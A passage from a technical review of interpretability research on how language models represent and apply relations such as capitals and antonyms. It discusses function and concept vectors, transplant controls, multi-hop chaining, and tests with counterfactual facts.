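GPT-J's accuracy without examples fell from 57.5% to 40% on average when Todd and colleagues used the vectors with 20 other prompt templates. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested larger changes to the prompts, using Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B). They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

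The function vectors were built from the heads with the largest average causal effect across all formats. "Concept vectors" were built from heads that encode the relation in the same way in every format. These heads were found by comparing each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar when two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format, and less similar when they didn't.

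The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, and their top 20 had between zero and four heads in common.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal if one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation. Function vectors and concept vectors were also orthogonal, even within the same question format.

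Function vectors for the same relation in different formats can be nearly orthogonal and still share a relation part. Suppose a format part makes up 90% of each vector's squared length, a relation part makes up the other 10%, and all the different parts are perpendicular to one another. Two relations in the same format have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while the same relation in two formats has a similarity of 0.1, even though the relation part is identical.

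Patching suggests that something carries over. When Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the increase was only 0.02.

They then tested whether the vectors could change a model's behaviour. Each prompt gave three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two English-to-French translations and a new word. Models tended to translate the new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most when the researchers added an antonym vector from each format, with gains in percentage points.

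| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31 and "dou" +27 (beginnings of French antonyms) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector carried over the language or format of the prompts it came from. Vectors from Spanish prompts also pushed the larger models towards French translations, so they may partly encode a general "foreign language" signal.

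The concept vectors were more consistent, but their effects were usually smaller when the formats matched. They had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. They could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but couldn't introduce one. The antonym figures are probably inflated, because Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the vectors' strength and the number of heads. None of the seven relations concerns facts about named entities.

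Opiełka and colleagues' results suggest that no single signal for a relation both drives the answer and stays the same across formats. They therefore argue that theories like that of Bu and colleagues, in which a model retrieves one vector per relation, need a separate vector for each format.

The function vector also depends on how the prompt specifies the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors both from examples and from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The two methods shared only 7 of their top 20 attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from the extra strength.

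### Where in the prompt the signal appears

A vector can also fail because researchers took it from the wrong token. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested this in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They used task vectors, a method from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), which copies the whole middle-layer state of one token from a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. (Task vectors also work for facts. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they raised accuracy on knowledge tasks from 7% to 63%.)

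Each example in the prompts had the form "Q: word A: answer". Once the model had read one full example, a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt was about from almost any formatting token. But the transplant worked reliably only with the colon just before the answer. With the other formatting tokens, accuracy stayed close to zero on most tasks. Qwen3 models behaved similarly, with a few more partial successes.

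A probe that identifies the relation from a state therefore doesn't show that transplanting the state can make the model apply the relation in another prompt. On two counting tasks, transplanting the state at the correct colon recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models had with 32 examples. When a task combined several different steps, the transplant often enabled only the first. Li and colleagues suggest that the models spread information about such tasks over several tokens, so transplanting a single state would miss some of it.

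### What a convincing transplant has to rule out

A transplant can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the relation. Four controls help rule out these reasons, in addition to the wrong-subject donor that Agarwal used.

| Control | Problem it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| A vector for the wrong operation | The effect comes from something many operations share, such as the answer format |
| Random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance of that size has a similar effect |
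| A patch that should change nothing | The patching procedure itself alters the output |
| Separate data for choosing and confirming | The chosen layer, head or task did well by luck |

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example of why transplant experiments need a control for the operation. In Qwen2.5-7B, one attention head mattered for calculations with clock times, and restoring its output repaired 82% of the damage from ablation. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. This increase isn't evidence that the output carried addition, because output from another subtraction prompt raised the same log-probability by 1.34.

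Quirke also tested a function vector. It raised success on comparison tasks from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

It's safer to compare a vector with several random ones than with the unmodified model, because random vectors can also change the model's behaviour. Their effect is often small. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), vectors for particular behaviours had an average effect of 0.124, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random vectors made some larger Qwen models drift towards English.

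The coding of the answers can also mislead. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an average standardised effect of 4.94 with the original coding and about zero when it is reversed. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) checks whether an effect depends on particular words by using donors that follow the same rule with different words.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) splits its items into two sets, using one to choose where to patch and the other to measure how well the patch works. The study repeats this with 200 different splits.

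### Moving "predecessor" from numbers to letters

Shan (2026) used all four controls in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of 16 symbols: the integers from 0 to 15, the letters from a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The three operations were successor, predecessor and reflection, which swaps the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Successor and predecessor wrap around, so the successor of 15 is 0.

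Take the number 3. Shan recorded the model's state when the prompt asked for its predecessor and subtracted the state when the prompt asked for its successor:

difference = state(predecessor of 3) − state(successor of 3)

Shan then added this difference to a prompt asking for the successor of i, which the model would normally answer with j. If the difference carries the change of operation, the model's answer should move towards h. The patch can't succeed by carrying over the answer for 3, which would be 2 or the matching letter c, because i corresponds to 8.

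The score is based on the lead of h over j, meaning the log-probability of h minus that of j:

recovery = (lead after patch − lead before patch) / (lead when the prompt asks for the predecessor − lead before patch)

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect on the lead, and a recovery of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the question.

Before looking at the confirmation data, Shan fixed 36 candidates, combining two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six changes of operation. Shan used the first part of the data to choose the layers to patch, 20 and 21 of 28. Five candidates passed in the first part and three in the second. Only the change from successor to predecessor between integers and letters, with one of the two wordings, passed in both (p = 0.007, corrected for 36 candidates).

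| Patch, in the confirmation data | Average recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Right change of operation | 0.55 |
| Wrong change of operation | 0.29 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.03 |
| Patches that should change nothing | 0 |

The success rate of one in 36 includes 30 candidates that Shan didn't patch because the model didn't answer the ordinary questions reliably enough in the confirmation data. Of the six that Shan patched, one succeeded. Shan repeated the successful test with different software and got the same estimates. This makes a software error less likely but doesn't test another model.

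The wrong operation is the most informative control here. If Shan had used only random vectors as controls, the operation would seem to account for a recovery of 0.52. But the wrong change of operation produced more than half of the full effect, which leaves only 0.27 attributable to the specific operation. That remainder was 0.37 from integers to letters but only 0.16 from letters to integers.

Studies that compare a transplant only with random vectors or an unmodified model may therefore overstate how much of the relation it carries. They may also overstate how general the effect is if they report results on the same data they used to choose the best layer or task. Of the five candidates that passed Shan's first test, two no longer qualified for patching in the second, and two more qualified but failed.

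This doesn't invalidate the results of Todd and colleagues. They measured whether the model gave the exact right answer, and a vector for the wrong relation is unlikely to produce "Amsterdam" for the Netherlands. They also used the same vector for every country, whereas Shan calculated a new difference for each symbol, which doesn't show that a single vector for "predecessor" exists. Function vectors are good evidence that a compact signal can start a task. Stricter controls are needed to show that this signal is the relation itself, independent of wording and format, and the comparison with concept vectors is evidence against that claim.

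We can also learn little from Shan's success about how models recall facts. The prompts for the successful candidate spelled out the rule, including what happens at the ends of the sequence, whereas capitals follow no rule.

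## Can relation operations be chained?

If a model computes something like get_capital(x), the operation should work whether the country x is named in the prompt or is the result of an earlier step. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of the country where the Leaning Tower of Pisa stands. It could first compute get_country(Leaning Tower of Pisa), which is Italy, and pass the result to get_capital. A model with only per-fact associations would need a stored link from the tower directly to Rome. Correct answers to two-step questions for which the model can't have stored such a link are therefore evidence against per-fact associations.

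Failure to chain is much weaker evidence. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, once for each token it produces. If "Italy" only becomes available after the layers that look up capitals, those layers can't use it, even if they work well when the prompt names Italy. The first operation's output may also have the wrong format for the next operation, as in the toy vector model.

### The compositionality gap

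In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested 18 two-step tasks of the form g(f(x)). In nine of them, both steps recall facts, such as a book's author and then that author's birth year, or a landmark's country and then that country's capital. (They left out landmarks in the capital itself.) The others include finding a word's antonym and translating it, adding 10 to a number and doubling the result, and cutting off a word's last letter and reversing the rest. Each prompt gave ten inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input, without describing the task or giving the intermediate answers.

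The compositionality gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, counting only questions for which it answers each step correctly on its own. For Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, it fell from 72% in Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, with no improvement after 70 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering, had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

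Some of these failures may come from trouble identifying the task much more than from trouble chaining relations. A model can know both facts and still not work out from ten examples that it should give the author's birth year. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction to each prompt, the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

### Right answers with and without an intermediate step

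Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked at how Llama 3 3B reached its correct answers. They applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded how high the intermediate answer ranked, scoring 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on.

When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the antonym appeared clearly before the answer. For "bogus", that means "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". The director's name didn't appear when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, so for *Cape Fear* the model would reach 1942 without "Martin Scorsese" becoming visible. In most examples, the intermediate answer was either clearly present or clearly absent, with 82% having a peak score of at least 0.5 or below 0.1.

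The average strength of the intermediate answer in a task explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks (r² = 0.22), and the intermediate answer often appeared when the final answer was wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where models often retrieve the intermediate entity but don't use it in their higher layers.

The arrangement of the model's word vectors better predicted which kind of processing occurred. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a constant offset from the input's vector to the final answer's vector and measured how close it came on new examples. The better the offset fitted, the more weakly the intermediate answer appeared in the model's states (r² = 0.65, over 12 tasks). Four other models gave similar results, but r² fell to 0.30 with a different method of reading the states.

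They suggest that a model skips the intermediate answer when the route from input to final answer is already simple. That direct route needn't be a separate link for each film. If one offset took every film to the right year, the model would be applying "birth year of the director" as a single relation, with one operation shared across films. But they measured only how close the offset came to the right vector, and the vectors for different years are probably similar, so an offset could score well by pointing towards birth years in general.

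To check whether the intermediate answers matter, Khandelwal and Pavlick patched states between tasks with the same first step. Suppose the donor task is to translate the antonym of "philosophical" into German, and the receiver task is to translate the antonym of "bogus" into Spanish. If the donor's state contains "practical", the patch should change the receiver's answer from "auténtico" to "práctico". On average, the original answer's score fell by 0.95, but the expected new answer's score rose by only 0.20. The score of the donor's own answer (here, "praktisch") rose slightly more, by 0.24, so the state carried information about the donor's second step (here, translating into German) as well as the intermediate answer.

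The effects were smaller for companies' headquarters and CEOs, but larger when the intermediate answer was visible than when it wasn't. No other task in the set starts by finding a film's director, so the check doesn't cover the clearest case of a missing intermediate answer. The logit lens may have failed to detect the director in that case.

### What chaining costs without written steps

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a network needs substantial computational resources to chain relations if it can't output its intermediate answers. For example, a club might have 4,096 members, each with one mentor and one neighbour who are also members. No two members share a mentor or a neighbour. Ann's mentor is Ben, and Ben's neighbour is Cara.

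In their single-step design, Ann's vector contains a code for her mentor, Ben, and a code for her neighbour. A small MLP picks out the code needed to answer the question. If the question is about the neighbour of Ann's mentor, the MLP can only retrieve Ben's code, which identifies him but contains nothing about his neighbour. That information is in Ben's own vector, which the network loads only if "Ben" appears in the text.

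The network could solve this with a table, using a wide MLP in each layer to match the current member and relation against every stored pair and return the next member. This would take a width on the order of 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. Alternatively, Ann's vector could contain the answers to all four two-step questions about her: her mentor's mentor, her mentor's neighbour, her neighbour's mentor and her neighbour's neighbour. With R relations and k steps, each member's vector would need Rᵏ codes, which is 65,536 for 16 relations and four steps.

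Writing down the intermediate answer avoids both drawbacks. Once the model has produced the word "Ben", it loads Ben's vector, and the same small MLP can pick out Cara. The table shows how the three designs grow, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Layers | Length of each vector | MLP width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table in the MLPs | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| All answers in the subject's vector | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
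| Written intermediate answers | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

No cleverer design can avoid the cost entirely. Let D be the number of bits in one member's vector and W the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a network that answers every k-step question correctly without written steps needs at least

W ≥ p × [Rᵏ(log₂N − 1) − D] − R × D

where p is N/(2R²ᵏ), rounded down. (A second constraint matters only for smaller vectors.) For two-step questions about the club, p is 128 and the bracket is 44 − D. If D is 24, just enough for two names of 12 bits each, the weights need at least about 2,500 bits. Once D reaches 44, roughly enough for four names, the requirement disappears. For vectors in between, the known designs need much more than this minimum, and the true cost is an open question.

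Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer networks on chains of up to four steps, with 2,048 subjects and up to 16 relations. With learned vectors and the steps written out, accuracy was nearly perfect throughout. Without the steps written out, accuracy dropped sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. This may have been due as much to the lack of a second layer as to the lack of space.

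A shared operation can therefore work for every subject and still not chain within a single pass through the network. A lookup table is the compact design that chains without long vectors, so successful chaining is not clear evidence of a shared operation.

### When and where the steps happen

The timing problem occurs in real models. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model could still answer with the song title or the word "performer" removed.

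They read the states with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into another prompt and has the model describe what the state refers to. When a model answered correctly, the method found the intermediate answer at the end of the first description ("the performer of Imagine") in 46% to 75% of cases, mostly in early layers. It found the final answer at the last token in 71% to 86% of cases, usually in later layers. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared around layer 9 on average, and the final answer around layer 14.

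When Llama 3 8B answered a two-step question incorrectly despite knowing both facts, the intermediate answer appeared about three layers later than when it answered correctly. The delay was smaller in three other models and absent in two more.

To test whether the second step had come too late, Biran and colleagues copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, then ran the model from there. This let the earlier layers process the later state. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer, which is good reason not to treat a failure as proof that an operation is missing. The test was lenient, though, because one successful pair was enough and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs to try.

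*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) also found that the second step was weaker. In one example, the first step is to identify the singer of "Superstition" as Stevie Wonder, and the second is to name his mother. In Llama 2, mentioning the right song strengthened the internal signal for Wonder about 70% of the time. Directly strengthening that signal brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when asked about Stevie Wonder's mother 60% of the time. Chance is 50% for each. Only the first effect grew clearly with model size.

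In longer chains, the final answer can appear at an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four steps. In Llama's correct answers to four-step questions, the final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate answer appeared at the subject around layer 6. In two-step questions, the final answer appeared about five layers after the intermediate one, as Biran and colleagues found.

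Their explanation is that the early layers produce likely answers from the wording as a whole, and later attention layers select among them, so an early candidate need not become the final answer. When they corrupted individual states, the early states near the end of the prompt mattered more than the subject's in GPT-J, especially in longer chains, but much less than the subject's in Llama 3 8B. The inversion therefore shows that a final answer can become available without the full chain, but not that the stronger model relies on that early answer.

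### Shortcuts past the intermediate answer

Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, the year the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. A model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year of her birth might say "United States" only because she and the country often appear together in text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts like this.

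They built a stricter set of 7,232 questions, in which the subject and the final answer never appear in the same document in a collection of about 4.8 billion. They also removed questions that a model could answer without the subject or by guessing from part of the subject's name. Then they tested 41 models, counting only questions for which a model knew both facts.

The best models got about 80% right when the intermediate answer was a country, as in the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only about 5% or 6% when it was a year. The 80% figure comes from only 166 questions, compared with 6,975 for years. Even so, the models are unlikely to have memorized a direct link from the university to the anthem, because they had probably never seen the two together. The intermediate answer also appeared more often in the models' states for the types of questions with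 higher success rates.

Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't filter their questions this way, so memorized links could explain some of the correct answers that had no visible intermediate step.

Fine-tuning can strengthen direct links too. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested prompts that combine the first subject with the second relation and skip the step between them, like asking for the capital of the Leaning Tower. Success on two-step questions depended on a higher probability of the final answer in these prompts. When a model still failed after fine-tuning, that probability had risen only slightly. A direct link would produce this pattern, but a model that fills in the missing step itself might too.

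### Chaining facts learned separately

The surest way to rule out a memorized link is to teach a model a new first fact in the chain and ask about its consequence. Shi (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. For example, one might teach the model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then ask the two-step question "Who is the head of state of that person's country?" Ordinary fine-tuning uses only sentences about the citizenship, so it creates no direct link from the person to Japan's head of state.

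After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time and knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. But they answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. They had answered 51% to 54% correctly with the original facts, which they had learned in pretraining.

Shi then took the original model's state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan" and used it to replace the state at the end of the phrase describing the country. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated entity instead gave at most 20%. In the original model, a similar replacement worked in early and middle layers but failed in late ones, which fits Biran and colleagues' explanation that the second step starts too late.

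The second step therefore still worked after fine-tuning, even with a representation of Japan taken from a different sentence. The problem was the representation of the country in the question. In a further experiment, Shi trained the models to make that representation resemble the one for "Japan" in an ordinary sentence. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than with the original facts, although the training included no two-step questions.

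A harder test removes the intermediate entity from every two-step training example. Zhang and Chen (2026) built a synthetic set of such questions in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A standard transformer and a looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once, both answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen also designed a looped model that passes the intermediate entity to the second loop as a token vector, as though the model had written the entity's name. Two of this model's three variants answered the questions almost perfectly when trained only to predict answers.

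This supports Ravfogel and colleagues' point that reloading an entity's vector lets a network reuse its single-step mechanism. But when Zhang and Chen trained the new design to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then fell. The model got worse at the second step while it could still recall both facts separately.

Chaining improves only slowly with scale. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2026) asked models for a birth year that they could find only through another person. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

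### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Todd and colleagues tried to combine the operations themselves. Their function vectors, built from the outputs of a few attention heads, each make a model perform one task. Given a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one vector makes the model copy the first country, another makes it copy the last, and a third makes it give the capital of the first. If position and task are separate parts of these vectors, simple arithmetic should produce a vector for the capital of the last country:

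last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on eight tasks that apply to the last item in a list. The middle column is for a function vector that Todd and colleagues built directly from examples of the task.

| Task for the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Direct vector, no examples | Combined vector, no examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of the country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
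| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalised word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the combined vector worked better than ten examples. It failed for antonyms and French translations, and was far less accurate than the examples for past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues suggest that combining vectors works when one part of the task selects a word and the other transforms it, because the model may use separate mechanisms for selecting and transforming.

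That also limits what the success for capitals can show about chaining. Choosing the last country in a list doesn't require recalling a fact, so the model never has to use a recalled answer as the input to another operation. A table with two-part keys would give the same result if the combined vector supplied the signal for "capital" and directed attention to "France".

### Which results rule out a direct link?

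| Result | Could a memorized direct link produce it? |
| --- | --- |
| Correct two-step answers about familiar facts | Yes |
| An intermediate answer visible in the model's states | Yes, if the model doesn't use it |
| Correct answers when subject and answer never appear together in training | Unlikely |
| A new first fact leads to the right new final answer | No, if training never states that answer for the subject |
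| A patched intermediate entity leads to that entity's answer | No |

The last two results are the best evidence from chaining, and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters produce both, though far from reliably. Feng and colleagues' transplanted step from cities to animals is similar evidence, since it worked for people whose new cities played no part in creating it. These results show that different subjects share the second step, but that step could be either an operation like get_capital or a lookup in a table with two-part keys, where Rome is stored under "Italy" and "capital".

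## Are counterfactual facts processed in the same way as true ones?

A shared operation for capitals would read the capital from the country's representation, whether or not the fact is true. If Poland's representation contained Tokyo instead of Warsaw, the operation should return Tokyo, using the same attention heads and MLPs to about the same degree. A model with only a separate association for each fact would need a new one for the false fact.

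A fair test needs true and false statements that match in everything except truth. They need the same wording and length, and both answers should be the same type of thing, such as a city. Familiarity also matters, because the true fact has usually appeared many times in the model's training data, while the false one has usually not appeared at all.

Researchers have inserted false facts into the prompt, the model's representation of the subject, and the model's weights. A false fact in the prompt mainly tests whether the model follows its context or its memory. Changing the subject's representation tests the step that reads the answer from it. Changing the weights tests whether the new fact is stored where that step can use it.

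### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make nearly 63,000 prompts. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models and recorded whether each reply contained the memorized capital or the one in the prompt.

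When the prompt stated a false capital for a country, Pythia 1.4B gave the memorized capital 43% of the time and the false one 26% of the time. It was more likely to give the memorized capital if the country appeared often in its training data. It was less likely to repeat a false capital that was common in that data, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. As models grew larger, they relied more on memory, at first mainly for the most common countries. Two false statements with the same wording can therefore have different effects, so a matched test has to control for the frequency of both the country and the city.

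Yu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that favour one answer over the other. In Pythia 1.4B, a head in layer 15 consistently raised the score of the memorized capital. When they multiplied the head's value vectors by −0.7, the model gave the false capital 86% of the time and the memorized one 4%. The negative factor makes the head lower the scores it would normally raise, which is a stronger intervention than switching the head off.

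This head affects capitals in general, so it's a shared component. But its weights favour geographical words of many kinds, and the intervention didn't have the same effect on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements from many domains. There, both the memorized and the false answers became less common, and more replies were neither.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts based on CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small preferred the false answer in 96% of them. Two attention heads in its last two layers did the most to favour the true answer, "Apple", by attending to "Google" and lowering its score. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false answer by five made the true answer win 50% of the time instead of 4%. The heads evidently suppress copying, so we can learn little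 from this improvement about how the model recalls who developed the iPhone.

The true answer also won more often when it was similar in meaning to the false one. In Pythia 6.9B, it won 30% of the time overall and almost 45% for the most similar pairs. Matching the answers by type is therefore not enough to make a true and a false fact comparable.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in both models but found that they depend heavily on the prompts. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50%, not counting prompts where it gave neither the true nor the false answer. Rephrasing the prompt had about as large an effect as changing the two heads. Much of the model's apparent preference for the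 false fact therefore came from its tendency to repeat a sentence.

Many of the prompts also contained the true answer, so a model could copy either that or the counterfactual one. More than half were about either vehicles or computers and electronics, and nearly all of these asked which company makes a product such as the "Honda Aviator". After Dotsinski and colleagues increased the two heads' attention, the true answer beat the counterfactual one most of the time only in these two categories and in internet and telecommunications.

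Attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialized. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The model may spread this work over more heads, or the logit lens used to find the heads may have missed the important ones.

### Copying can replace recall

The main difficulty with putting false facts in the prompt is that the model no longer has to recall anything. Merullo and colleagues showed this with true statements. Without the answer in the prompt, GPT-2 Medium's top word was "Poland" for several layers before "Warsaw" replaced it at layer 19. When the prompt already said that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" was the top word from layer 16 and "Poland" never came first, so the argument-then-answer pattern that had suggested a get_capital operation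 disappeared.

They also removed MLPs, starting with the last layer. The clearest figures come from a task about coloured objects, in which the prompt shows one solved example before the question. If the example's answer is "silver", the model can copy "brown" from the list of objects, but if it is "Silver", the model has to turn "brown" into "Brown", which isn't in the prompt. Removing 24 MLPs from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, reduced accuracy by 17% when the model could copy the answer and by 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalise it. The results for capital cities showed the same trend.

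This makes it hard to learn anything about get_capital by stating facts in the prompt. Suppose we compare a true capital that the model recalls with a false one that it reads in the prompt. The model will probably use different components for the two even if it has a shared operation, because only the first requires recall. If we instead state both capitals in the prompt, the model can copy both. It will then use the same components for both, even if it stores every capital separately.

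A model that gives a false answer may still be retrieving the true one. When GPT-J repeated falsehoods from its prompts, Hernandez and colleagues could often still use linear maps to decode the true answer from the model's representation of the subject.

### Changing one attribute inside the model

Changing the subject's representation prevents the model from copying the false answer, because that answer never appears in the text. Ravfogel and colleagues did this successfully in small synthetic networks.

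In a pretrained model, researchers first have to find the part of the state that encodes the attribute. Let p be the receiver's state, d the donor's state, and R a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one. The patched state is

p + Rᵀ(Rd − Rp)

This gives p the donor's values along the chosen directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. In the toy vector model with four countries, R would be [I 0], which selects the capital half.

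*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such swaps that covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, language, continent and time zone. Suppose the receiver prompt asks which continent Paris is on, and the donor prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the directions for "continent" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". If the receiver prompt asks what language people in Paris speak, the same swap should leave "French" unchanged.

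The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as intended. The Iso score, short for isolation, is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two. A method that did nothing would get about 50% overall, with a Cause score near 0% and an Iso score near 100%.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods for changing one attribute of an entity in Llama 2 7B while preserving the rest. Replacing the whole state of the entity's last token scored 40.5%, because it changed the other attributes too. The best method, which used directions trained to change only the target attribute, scored 60.1% on entities it had not been trained on and 65.6% on new prompts about familiar entities. The separation between attributes improved through the layers, and for the country of a city it was best at layer 16 of 32, which fits the account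 of subject enrichment.

A later method, *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), trains a second network to choose both the directions and the tokens to patch in Llama 3 8B. Compared with the earlier method, it raised the Cause score for cities from 55.8% to 70.8% and the Iso score from 77.9% to 93.9%. So in this model, it's often possible to change one fact about a city without changing the others.

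A powerful search can also find directions that force the desired answer but that the model doesn't normally use. For example, the second network could learn to make a change only when the question is about the targeted attribute, which would give a perfect Iso score without isolating anything. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the question's attribute from the network, but there were still signs of the problem. For city names with three tokens, the method usually read the attribute from the donor's last token but wrote it into the receiver's second-last token. When Sun and colleagues encouraged the network to treat donor and receiver alike, the scores for cities were still good, at 76.9% and 90.9%.

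*MIB* (2025), a broader interpretability benchmark, includes part of RAVEL and states the hypothesis as a small causal model. In this model, the city determines its country, continent and language, the prompt determines which of these to return, and a final step selects it. The final step is a shared operation because it works the same way for every city. Half of the test questions are about the attribute that the patch targets, so doing nothing again scores about 50%. At the best layer of Llama 3.1, the most successful method scored 83% for continents, 70% for languages and 64% for countries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in the benchmark's competition, but the extra flexibility of these methods makes the concern about forced answers more serious.

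In RAVEL, all five methods that learned from labelled examples had particular trouble separating a city's country from its language, which suggests that the model itself entangles the two. *SAEBench* (2025) describes the ideal result as a model that places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. However, if the model works out a city's language partly from its country, changing the country should also change the language. RAVEL would count that as a failure even if the model processed the false country exactly like a true one.

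These benchmarks come closer than any prompt-based test to showing that later layers process false facts in the same way as true ones. But they measure only the answers, not whether the same heads and MLPs produce "Asia" for the altered Paris and "Europe" for the normal one. They also cover the country of a city but not the capital of a country.

### Did the patch move an answer or a pointer?

Suppose a patch from Tokyo makes the model place Paris in Japan. The patched directions may encode "Japan" itself, or they may encode something about Tokyo's identity that a later layer uses to look up Tokyo's country. The output would be "Japan" either way, because Tokyo is a real city whose country the model already knows.

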